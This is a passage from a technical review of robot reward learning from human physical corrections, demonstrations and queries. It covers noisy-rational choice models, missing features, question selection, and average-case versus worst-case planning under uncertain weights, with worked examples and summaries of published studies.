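| Vague, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, after a language model clarified it using the demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |

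Clarifying the instruction removed many false alarms, but the model missed a slightly larger share of the relevant numbers, and misses do more harm than false alarms when the mask is hard. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, soft masks from the language model cut regret by 44.8% compared with no masks.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further and lets a language model add, remove or broaden features in the list. Across seven simulated types of mismatch between the robot's features and the person's, its method, FLEX, earned between 0.91 and 1.00 of the possible reward on a normalised scale. A method that could only add features earned between 0.59 and 1.00, and a single open-ended request to the language model between 0.64 and 0.99. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly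 better than the add-only method at understanding their intent.

Broadening a feature settles questions that pushes leave open. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can widen "distance from the laptop" to "distance from electronics", so the laptop and the phone share one weight. That is a sensible guess for most people, but if this person's phone is broken and used as a paperweight, no push past both objects together will reveal the mistake. According to the paper, the approach handles widely held preferences easily and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also uses language only to decide which features matter, so saying "even further away" doesn't change their weights. The study hardly tested unusual preferences, because participants taught ones the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

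### When an assumption may settle the trade-off

A critic could object that the designer or a language model has set how much clearance counts against speed, which the person was supposed to determine. The proof with the laptop and the phone shows that this is true in directions that the corrections don't test, where the result depends on the prior alone. In directions that they do test, enough reliable evidence outweighs any prior that gave the truth some probability, although the prior can dominate for the first few corrections.

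A robot cannot avoid relying on a prior. Even one that changes its weights as little as possible implicitly uses a prior centred on its starting weights. A uniform prior is not neutral either, because it depends on which ratio of the weights is used. Suppose the clearance weight is between half and twice the speed weight. The probability that clearance matters more than speed is two-thirds if all values of clearance divided by speed are equally likely, but one-third if all values of speed divided by clearance are equally likely.

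Gustafson calculates how much an untestable assumption can reduce or increase error, using a survey that tested 787 people for HIV but lacked 36 of the results. The survey determines how common HIV is if people with missing results are as likely to be positive as the rest, but no amount of such data can test that assumption. Giving it a prior probability of one half reduced the typical error by 16% when the assumption held in half of the cases, and increased the error by 12% when the assumption never held. This prior limits the loss when the assumption is false, but it helps only if the assumption is true reasonably often.

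The survey also raised the assumption's probability from 0.5 to 0.79 without testing it. The probability rose because the rival model's prior gave a low probability to so few missing results. A robot's posterior can likewise move towards one explanation for reasons unrelated to what the person wants.

An assumption about a direction in weight space that the corrections don't inform is easiest to accept when it is based on other evidence, such as the person's own words or the choices of similar users. It is also acceptable when it makes little difference, as with how weight is split between the laptop and the phone while they lie together.

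A designer can check how much the prior affects the inferred weights by inferring them from the same corrections under two very different priors. With the two Gaussian priors described earlier, the sum of the laptop and phone weights is 1 both times, so the pushes determined it, but the laptop's weight is 0.5 under one prior and 0.99 under the other.

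## Noisy corrections and missing features

Enough corrections can outweigh the prior, but only if the robot interprets them correctly. It may misinterpret them if its model of the person is wrong about how reliably people act on their preferences, or if its features leave out something people care about.

Most methods assume noisy-rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice, which is the probabilistic formula with the coefficient β. When the only options are the robot's plan and the pushed plan, it becomes

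P(push | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·ΔΦ)).

In the cup example, the push away from the laptop loses 0.23 under the current weights, (1, 0.2, 0.5), and gains 0.37 under (1, 1.2, 0.5). Suppose the robot initially gives each set of weights a probability of one half.

| β | Probability of the push under the current weights | Probability under the higher clearance weight | Posterior of the higher clearance weight |
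|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The same push is weak evidence if the robot assumes β = 1 and nearly conclusive if it assumes β = 20. If the current weights were right and the person only bumped the arm by accident, a robot that assumes β = 20 now gives those weights a probability of 1%.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

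Designers often use the same β, such as 1, for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each kind. They gave people a known reward to pursue, recorded their choices, and picked the β that made those choices most likely. For example, someone who picks the better of two plans 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2 has a β of about 5, because the natural logarithm of the odds is about 1 and 1/0.2 = 5.

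Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β in simulated grid worlds on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the fitted β led to much lower regret than β = 1 and about the same regret as the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. They explain this by proving that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the table, it falls from 0.44 to 0.01.

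They also claim that if the person never errs, no reward is a more likely explanation than the true one, whatever β the robot assumes. This is not always true. At β = 5, as in the earlier example with priors, the push is stronger evidence for a clearance weight of 3 than for one of 0.6, even if 0.6 is the true weight. A low β can therefore lead the robot to favor the wrong weight even when the person is perfectly accurate, although the simulations support erring on the low side.

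Real mistakes are often systematic. The researchers simulated people who ignored the distant future, people who focused on the most intense moments, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with the third. The best β for an optimistic or pessimistic person varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted during calibration worked poorly for other rewards. When people were extremely short-sighted, the formula could fit their behaviour closely, but it fitted about equally well under every reward, so the robot could not tell which one was true.

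The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should request. A demonstration is a choice among very many paths, so it is highly informative when people are accurate. When they are inaccurate, the robot often learns little about the reward from the path they demonstrate, and a well-chosen comparison of two paths is more informative.

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, using slippery controls that made demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The experiments covered demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not corrections. Pushing a heavy arm is probably more like giving a demonstration with slippery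 controls than answering a comparison, so β = 1 could be too high for it, depending on the scale of the weights.

### Training people to fit the model

The mismatch can also shrink if people change how they give feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to bring people's comparisons closer to the model a learner assumes, without changing what those people want. They used the two models that Knox and colleagues compared earlier, one based on total reward and one on regret.

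Participants learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. In one experiment, some participants saw each route's total reward on screen, and others saw its regret. Each group's choices fit the corresponding preference model significantly better than a control group's did, and the rewards learned from those choices usually led to near-optimal behaviour more often. The experiment shows only that people can be influenced. It is not a practical method, because a designer who could display the true totals would not need to learn the reward.

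A second experiment trained participants instead, with ten people in each group. They practised calculating one of the two quantities, then compared 50 pairs of routes without seeing it. Again, both groups' comparisons moved closer to the model they had learned. Training in regret also improved the rewards learned from those comparisons, but training in total reward led to comparatively poor ones, so closer agreement with the assumed model does not guarantee a better result.

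People trained on the delivery game then judged routes in a space game with different rewards, and only the training in total reward carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and the control group's choices were already fairly close to the regret model. They also tried changing only the question on the screen, which had significant effects for some models in some settings.

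The researchers taught all the participants which rewards to work with, so these experiments could not detect whether someone with their own goals would follow the taught rule at the expense of what they want. A similar approach to corrections could ask people to change one thing at a time, which would make the one-feature rule's assumption more accurate.

### Corrections that depend on one another

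Multiplying the likelihoods of several pushes assumes each push makes sense by itself. But a person may have to make one thing worse to fix another. Li, Canberk and colleagues study this in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, where two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong container. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the right container stretches or squeezes the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape.

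In this example, which uses invented numbers, the features are progress towards the right container and the shape of the bag. The first push changes them by (+0.6, −0.4) and the second by (0, +0.4). Each push has an effort penalty of 0.1.

| Weights (progress, shape) | Net gain from first push | Net gain from second push | Net gain from both | Best net gain possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), shape matters | −0.3 | +0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
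| (1, 0), shape does not matter | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With β = 5, a robot that treats the pushes separately favours "shape does not matter" by about two to one, because the first push looks like a serious mistake for anyone who cares about the bag's shape. Together, the two pushes are the best available choice for someone who cares about shape, whereas someone who does not would have stopped after the first. If the robot compares each total with the best possible total, it favours "shape matters" by exp(5 × 0.1), or about 1.6 to 1.

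Li and colleagues score a sequence of K corrections by

D = Σ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξ_Hᵗ) − γ Σ‖uₜ‖²,

where ξ_Hᵗ is the plan after correction t and uₜ is the force applied. Here α is a decay factor that gives earlier plans less weight, not a learning rate, and γ sets the cost of effort. Including the intermediate plans reflects an assumption that people will not accept a disaster along the way, such as crushing the groceries, to save a push. The likelihood of the sequence is exp(D) divided by the exponential of the highest D that a person with those weights could have achieved in K corrections. Finding that maximum means choosing both when to push and how hard. The researchers sample the timings at random, optimise the forces for each, and store the results for a set of candidate weights beforehand, so the robot can update its estimate during the task.

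Nine people corrected two real robot arms in five runs each. The researchers told the participants which of three weight settings to convey and then applied three methods to the recorded corrections.

| Method | Runs in which it identified the right weights |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% |
| Final path compared with the original path | 53% |
| Each correction separately | 31% |

Treating the corrections separately did no better here than random guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. The final path was a poor guide because people could not fix everything in one run, so the arms kept the right distance from obstacles in some places and held the bag properly in others. In a simulation with 15 other people, the final path worked about as well as the sequence of corrections with one robot, but much worse with two. The advantage of using the sequence is therefore clearest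 in tasks where people can correct only part of the problem at a time. The advance search would take far more computation with many unknown weights instead of three candidates.

### Pushes about something the robot does not represent

The robot cannot learn a preference about something its features don't include, whatever the value of β and however the pushes are grouped. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot to keep it farther from her body. If the robot has no feature for that distance, it may conclude that she wants it closer to the table.

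Suppose the person in the cup example is sitting on the opposite side of the arm from the laptop. They push the arm away from themselves, which moves it towards the laptop and slows it down, with ΔΦ = (−0.1, −0.2, 0). A fixed step with α = 0.5 changes the weights from (1, 0.2, 0.5) to (0.95, 0.1, 0.5). After three such pushes, the weights are (0.85, −0.1, 0.5), which reward the robot for passing close to the laptop, even though the person has never expressed any view about the laptop.

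Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of missing features. A Bayesian robot divides all its probability among the weight settings in its model, even when none of them explains a person's push well. With Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter, each push can make the robot more certain of the wrong weights.

### Learning less when the fit is poor

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's features can explain what the person did. If β is low under every setting of the weights, the person may care about something the features omit.

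A full calculation over β and the weights is too slow during a push, so they estimate β from wasted effort:

1. The robot works out how the push, u, changed its features.
2. It finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed them in the same way.
3. It calculates β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of entries in u and λ is the penalty on effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with a force of 4 and accidentally sideways with a force of 1. A downward push of 4 would have been enough, so the wasted effort is 17 − 16 = 1. Someone who wants the arm away from their body pushes sideways with a force of 3 and accidentally down with a force of 1. A downward push of 1 would have changed the height by the same amount, so the wasted effort is 10 − 1 = 9, and β̂ is one ninth as large as in the first case.

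To learn what counts as a low β̂, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a specific feature, then calculated β̂ with and without that feature in the robot's list. The estimate was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have changed the wrong weights.

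The robot uses these recordings to judge how likely it is that its features explain a new push. The weight update becomes

θ′ = θ + αvΔΦ,

where v lies between 0 and 1 and rises with that probability. At v = 1 this is the usual fixed step, and at v = 0 the robot ignores the push. With v = 0.1, the three pushes away from the person would lower the laptop's clearance weight from 0.2 to 0.17 instead of −0.1.

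Twelve people tested the method on a real arm carrying a cup. The robot had the feature they needed to correct in two tasks and lacked it in two others. When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret than the fixed step, and its weights wandered less. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since learning less from a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the missing preference.

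### Adding a feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when β̂ is low. The person then provides feature traces, which are short movements from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach closeness to their body, they would start with the robot's arm near themselves, move it away, and repeat this from other directions and heights.

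A neural network learns to score each position between 0 and 1. Along a trace, every earlier position should score higher than every later one, so a trace with 39 positions provides 741 comparisons. The method also treats the starting positions of different traces as equal, and likewise the end positions. Ten such traces provide 7,500 comparisons from only ten movements by the person.

The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. If closeness to the person fell by 0.5, the push now has ΔΦ = (−0.1, −0.2, 0, −0.5). The method updates only the feature that changed most, so with α = 0.5 the new feature's weight becomes −0.25 and the laptop feature's weight stays at 0.2.

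Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared this with learning a neural-network reward from full demonstrations. With an expert's data from a real arm, their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data they tried. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Rewards built on the participants' features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, though an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

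The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify what is missing after a push. Something as abstract as comfort may be hard to show by moving an arm. The network also learned poorly from positions and orientations together, so the researchers gave it only one or the other for each feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning from demonstrations, with people teaching each feature separately before the combined reward.

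A person can also describe the missing feature in words. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) adds this option to coactive learning, for tasks such as planning a holiday. Each time the user improves a suggestion, the system checks whether any list of weights fits all the improvements so far. If not, it prompts the user to explain why the latest version is better. An answer such as "I prefer indoor activities during winter" becomes a new feature with a starting weight of zero.

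In the cup example, the original push and the two later corrections, one to save time and one to level the cup, require all three weights to be positive. A push away from the person, with ΔΦ = (−0.1, −0.2, 0), then cannot be an improvement under any remaining weights, so the robot would ask for a reason. If that push had come first, a negative weight on speed or clearance would have explained it, and the robot would not have asked.

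Teso and colleagues extend the regret bound for coactive learning by adding a term for the part of each improvement that comes from features the system lacks. If the same important feature keeps being missing, this term may not shrink, however many corrections the system receives.

In tests with 20 simulated users whose preferences depended on 50 features, the method started with two features and reached zero median loss after 41 rounds, by which time it had about 30 features. A learner with all 50 features from the start needed 11 rounds, while learners limited to a random 80% or fewer of the features never reached zero median loss. In a harder trip-planning task, the method acquired about 20 features by round 50 and did about as well as a learner that had started with about 75. The simulated users could always name a relevant feature, which real people may find harder.

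### A careless person or a missing feature?

Ghosal and colleagues interpret a low β as a sign that the person makes many mistakes, while in methods for detecting missing features it is a sign that the robot's list of features is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. Reducing the update is sensible in either case, but asking for a new feature is sensible only if one is missing. If the person is just careless, teaching a new feature would waste their time, and the robot might then use it to explain accidental corrections.

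The estimate can also be low when people are careful and the feature is present. In a separate study of demonstrations, participants kept a cup close to a table by lowering it gradually. The robot's feature summed the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path under that feature lowered the cup to table height immediately. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, though all 12 together indicated the right feature.

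The opposite error is harder to notice. When participants tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but not for the person. In the example the researchers highlight, it concluded with high confidence that the laptop mattered, so β̂ would not have prompted it to ask for help. Adding more known features makes such coincidences more likely, because any one act then has more possible explanations.

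More varied evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If the person is careless | If a feature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for corrections towards a known goal that uses only the robot's features | β̂ stays low | β̂ rises |
| Repeat the task in the same scene | Unexplained movements vary in direction | They keep the same direction |
| Move the person or a nearby object | Unexplained movements do not follow it | They follow it if the feature concerns it |
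| Add a feature and predict later corrections | Predictions do not improve | Predictions improve |

A few repeated corrections can provide strong evidence. If accidental pushes were equally likely to go left or right, nine or more out of ten would go left only about 1% of the time. But a person who always misjudges distances would produce the same pattern as a missing feature, so repetition works best together with corrections made toward the known goal, where the misjudgement should still appear.

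Teso and colleagues tried using a statistical test to estimate whether contradictory corrections came from noise or from a missing feature. It performed no better than asking the user whenever no weights fit the corrections. Their simulated users may have been too accurate for the test to matter, because the noise in their preferences was only a tenth as large as the typical weight. A more demanding experiment would have the same people correct a robot both while distracted and while attentive, with the feature they care about included in the robot's feature list in some trials and left out in others.

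## What to do while the weights are uncertain

A robot usually has to act while several weight settings still fit all the human behavior it has observed. It can look for evidence that distinguishes between those settings, choose a plan that does acceptably well under all of them, or let a person stop it.

### Scenes that separate the candidates

After the three corrections in the cup example, two explanations of the original push remained. Either clearance matters more, with weights of (1, 0.6, 0.5) for speed, clearance and uprightness, or speed matters less, with (0.2, 0.2, 0.5). A new scene helps tell these apart only if the two settings lead to different plans there. If they lead to the same plan, the person will react the same way whichever is right.

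Both settings give the original push away from the laptop a gain of 0.01, so seeing it again would not help the robot choose between them. If someone removes the laptop, the robot only has to trade speed against uprightness. A path that is 0.6 faster and 0.6 less upright then gains 0.30 under the first setting and loses 0.18 under the second, so a scene without the laptop may be the best one for interpreting the push.

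Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, choose questions by their expected information. Their robot trains three neural-network rewards on the same feedback, then shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It looks for a pair on which each network is confident but the networks disagree. If p is the probability that a candidate gives to the person choosing the first path, their formula is equivalent to

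information = H(average of p) − average of H(p),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the answer is. With two equally likely candidates, one bit of information would settle which is right. This table applies the formula to the two settings above, with β = 5.

| Change in speed, clearance and uprightness | Gain if clearance matters more | Gain if speed matters less | Information in bits |
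|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, +0.6, −0.1), the original push | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |
| (0, +0.5, +0.5) | +0.55 | +0.35 | 0.02 |
| (+0.2, 0, −0.2) | +0.10 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| (+0.6, 0, −0.6) | +0.30 | −0.18 | 0.22 |

Under both settings, the person is almost equally likely to give either answer to the first question, and their answer to the second is fairly predictable. The last two questions are about the same trade-off, but the larger one yields more than seven times as much information because the person is less likely to answer it wrongly. Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter, described earlier, can be used to choose scenes in a similar way.

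### How often the robot can surprise someone

A robot that cannot choose its scenes will still learn from its mistakes. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study how many mistakes such a robot will make. A person has fixed weights θ* that apply to every task, and each task adds a reward R that the robot knows, such as a bonus for parking the car. The robot proposes a plan. If the plan falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and shows the robot the best plan.

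The robot keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and plans with its centre, c. Write Δ for the features of the person's plan minus those of the robot's. Each surprise then has these consequences:

1. The robot's plan was the best one under its own guess, so (c + R)·Δ ≤ 0.
2. The person's plan is better by more than ε, so (θ* + R)·Δ > ε.
3. Subtracting removes the known reward and leaves (θ* − c)·Δ > ε. The true weights therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre, and the robot can discard the other side.
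4. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half has less volume than the old one. With three weights, the volume falls by at least 12%.
5. No cut removes a setting whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The volume therefore cannot shrink forever, and neither can the list of surprises grow forever.

With d weights, each between −1 and 1, and suitably scaled features, the robot makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) surprising mistakes. For three weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is 101, however many tasks the robot faces. The perceptron's guarantee is weaker in this respect, because total regret can keep growing under it, though more and more slowly. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

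The second step requires only a plan that is better by more than ε, so the argument also covers a correction that improves the plan by more than ε without reaching the best plan. It does not cover mistaken corrections, or corrections that improve the plan by ε or less. The paper contains no experiments, and its model assumes that the person always notices a bad plan.

The robot learns much faster if it can choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues describe a task in which the person decides, in each situation, whether to stay and collect its unknown reward or leave for a place whose reward is zero. The robot adds a known bonus or penalty to each situation and sees whether the person stays. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the situation's reward is at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the possible range of every situation's reward at once, so four demonstrations locate all the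 rewards to within 0.1, even if there are thousands of situations.

Robots rarely have such freedom. If the robot can vary the bonuses but has to stay in one environment, it can learn a feature's weight only if the available plans differ in that feature. Amin and colleagues score an environment by how much its plans vary in the direction where they vary least, and their limit on the final error is inversely proportional to this score. The score is zero for the phone lying against the laptop.

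A single path from the person is also a noisy sample if outcomes involve chance. For that case, Amin and colleagues have the person take over at the point where the robot went wrong, since someone restarting from the beginning might never reach it. The robot then pools a batch of these examples before each cut to the set of possible weights, which raises the limit on mistakes by a factor of about 1/ε².

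### Asking made-up questions

A robot can avoid the limits of a real scene by inventing the options it asks about. In August 2026, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* proposed asking for a choice between two invented outcomes. The designer's system finds a point deep inside the region of weights that still fit, draws a plane through it, and describes two outcomes whose feature difference is perpendicular to that plane. Either answer rules out a large part of the region.

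In the cup example with the speed weight set to 1, the corrections left the clearance weight between about 0.56 and 2. The system could ask whether the person would give up 0.64 of speed for 0.5 of clearance. A "yes" would mean the weight is above 1.28, the middle of that range. Five such questions would narrow the range's width from 1.44 to about 0.05. With n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the radius of the starting box and ε is the permitted error.

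The bound assumes that every answer is correct, but late questions are hard to answer correctly. Once the clearance range is 0.05 wide, the two outcomes in a question of this size differ in value by about 0.01 at most, and a person with β = 5 would pick the better one about 51% of the time. The method's constraints also never conflict, so a wrong answer would go unnoticed, as with the directional method.

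Invented outcomes may also be hard to judge. Someone who knows at once that a robot arm is too near a laptop may have no opinion about 0.5 units of clearance. The method can round the numbers to make them easier to read, but the paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear how well people could judge these outcomes.

### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot needs to know only whether the person was paying attention to a feature. Someone who guides a cup past a laptop at distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, while keeping the cup's uprightness between 0.80 and 0.82, may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it. Under the model that Merker and colleagues presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, the robot cannot distinguish these cases from the demonstrations, because the data are the same whether the person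 gives a feature no weight or pays it no attention.

Their method, ASQ, uses the variation to decide what to ask:

1. It calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with simulated behaviour in which the robot either pursued or ignored that feature, since a spread of 0.3 may be large for one feature and normal for another.
3. It picks the set of neglected features that best explains the whole pattern, using a language model to rule out features that no one is likely to care about.
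4. It names those features to the person and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.
5. It learns from both sets, trusting the first mainly on the features that varied little and the second mainly on the features it asked about.

In simulation, the method learned a better reward than asking about features at random in all four cases where the demonstrator had neglected one feature. When the demonstrator had neglected two features, the advantage depended on which two.

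The evidence from the twelve people who guided a real arm is less clear. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named a feature, but got worse by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. However, the researchers applied the weighting from the fifth step only when the robot named a feature. Without this weighting, the reward in that condition also got worse, by 0.017. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the robot taking into account what it had asked about, and it is uncertain how much better the demonstrations themselves were.

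The researchers in this study chose which feature the robot named, so it always named the right one. The study therefore tested the effect of asking people about a feature, but not whether the robot could detect which feature to ask about. Naming a feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and as many participants preferred to watch the robot's behaviour first as preferred to hear what it was unsure of.

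### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person can also create a scene that provides information about the weights. In FERRET (Ngui et al., October 2026), the robot replays a fixed motion while the person edits a virtual scene until that motion becomes acceptable. Speed, posture and path length stay the same, so only the object that moved can explain why the motion became acceptable.

One test of FERRET used a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that did not matter. When the data consisted of robot movements away from the two objects, every model learned to avoid the whole area. When the laptop itself moved, the version of FERRET with hand-built descriptions of each object's position relative to the gripper learned something close to the right feature. Two versions that had to learn these relations avoided too wide an area, and an older feature-learning method did not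 connect the change with the laptop at all.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the data themselves, so their results show what a robot could learn from ideal edits, but not which edits people would make. FERRET also learns what to avoid but not how much it matters. Ngui and colleagues suggest that an edit could reveal the weight if the person stops editing as soon as the motion becomes acceptable. At that point the person should be indifferent, which would give an equation in the weights, whereas an ordinary correction gives only an inequality. They leave this idea and a user study to future work.

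### Combining types of feedback

Different kinds of feedback leave different ambiguities in the weights, so combining them should leave fewer. Mehta and Losey combine demonstrations, corrections and rankings in one learner by turning each into comparisons. The learner makes small random changes to a demonstrated path and treats the original as better than the altered versions. It does the same with the corrected part of a path, which it also treats as better than what the robot was going to do. Rankings are already comparisons, so the learner uses them directly.

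In a simulation with six pieces of feedback, using two of each of the three types led to lower regret than using six of one type or three each of two types. Among the single types, corrections did best, probably because the robot updated its behaviour after each one, so the next addressed a current mistake. Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks. The learner that combined feedback types had lower regret than all three rival algorithms on one task, and lower regret than two of the three on each of the other tasks. The rivals also differed from it in ways other than the feedback they used, so the simulation is better evidence for mixing feedback types.

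The mixed learner uses neural networks and needs no list of features. In another simulation, methods that knew all the relevant features did as well as the network or better after 20 interactions, but the network usually did better when a feature was missing from their list.

### Planning for the average or for the worst

If no more evidence is available, the robot has to choose a plan without knowing the exact weights. Suppose the speed weight is 1, every path keeps the cup equally upright, and the clearance weight w is either 0.6 or 2, both of which fit the three corrections. The last column gives each path's larger regret across the two values of w.

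| Path | Speed | Clearance | Reward if w = 0.6 | Reward if w = 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Wide detour | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.00 | 0.28 |

Average-case planning picks the path with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this is the same as planning with the average weights. If the robot gives w = 2 a probability of 5%, the average is 0.67 and it takes the direct path. At 50%, the average is 1.3 and it takes the detour. This method takes little computation, but *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) acknowledges that it doesn't account for how uncertain the robot is. A robot that is certain that w = 1.3 behaves exactly like one that gives 0.6 and 2 equal probability.

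Worst-case planning needs no probabilities, but the designer must decide how to measure reward. The planner picks the path with the highest minimum reward. Here, w = 0.6 gives the lower reward on every row, so it picks the direct path. If the designer instead scores closeness to the laptop as a penalty from −1 to 0, rather than scoring clearance from 0 to 1, every reward falls by w. The minimum rewards become −0.7, −0.2 and 0, and the robot takes the wide detour, although neither the scene nor the person's preferences have changed. Measuring rewards relative to a fixed reference, such as standing still, removes this dependence on the zero point, but the result then depends on the reference chosen.

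Regret avoids the problem because adding the same constant to every reward for one value of w leaves the regret unchanged. The detour has the smallest maximum regret under either scoring.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) generalises this rule. It starts from the set of all rewards that fit the feedback and a loss that depends on how the robot will use the output. For planning, the loss is regret. The robot chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, and that loss measures how inadequate the feedback is for that use.

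In one small example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle on a road, and the learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. Most methods would pick one reward that fits and use its answer, which risks an error of up to 1.64.

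The range also includes zero, so the feedback does not determine which way Alice would rather steer. A learner that picked one fitting reward would not detect this ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that some problems have no good robust answer, in which case the robot needs more feedback or the designer has to accept a weaker guarantee. A robot can therefore use the worst-case loss to decide when to stop planning and ask for more feedback.

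### A written reward as evidence

The same ambiguity arises when a designer writes the weights by hand. Someone who tunes a self-driving car's reward in fine weather may never have thought about wet roads. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), treats the written weights as evidence about the true ones. It assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the scenes they had in mind:

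P(written weights | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)),

where ξ is the plan that a robot would make in those scenes if it followed the written weights.

Suppose a designer considered only maps with grass and dirt, and the robot then meets lava. No plan on the original maps touched lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the likelihood and keeps its prior distribution. A robot that uses inverse reward design therefore treats that weight as unknown, while one that follows the written reward treats it as zero and walks across the lava.

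A robot that is unsure of the weight on lava may still cross it if it plans for the average case. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves 3 units of reward, and lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The shortcut is then worth −7, 3 or 13, which averages 3, so an average-case planner takes it. A worst-case planner goes around. The 2017 work on inverse reward design used cautious planning of this kind. On simulated maps with lava that the designer had not anticipated, its robot crossed lava far less often than one that followed the reward as written.

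Ratner and colleagues use the same model to make weights easier to tune. Tuning one set of weights for many scenes is frustrating, because fixing the behaviour in one scene often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write separate weights for each scene, treat every set as evidence about a common reward, and plan with the average of the posterior. Across two user studies, one with simple maps and one with a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time than tuning a single set for all the scenes, and regret in new scenes was 69.8% lower. The participants were reproducing behaviour that the researchers had chosen. The results suggest that average-case planning works well when the evidence covers the features that matter, which it does not in the lava example.

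### The cost of caution

A worst-case planner would avoid a square of gold just as it avoids lava, because it has as little information about one as about the other. In a building where almost everything is new, it might not move at all, which also has a downside if someone is waiting for coffee.

Caution also gives the least plausible settings the most influence. If the robot in the table adds w = 10 to its candidates, the regrets under that setting are 6.3, 2.6 and 0, and it switches to the wide detour, even if only one person in a thousand has such a weight. The addition would barely affect an average-case planner, because it would raise the average weight by about 0.01.

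A compromise is to plan for the worst case among weight settings that together hold, say, 95% of the posterior probability. Losey and O'Malley's planner does something similar, using a range of one standard deviation on each side of its estimate. The robot then ignores very unlikely settings, but it again depends on its prior, and a bad prior can place the true weights in the excluded 5%.

### Why an uncertain robot gains by deferring

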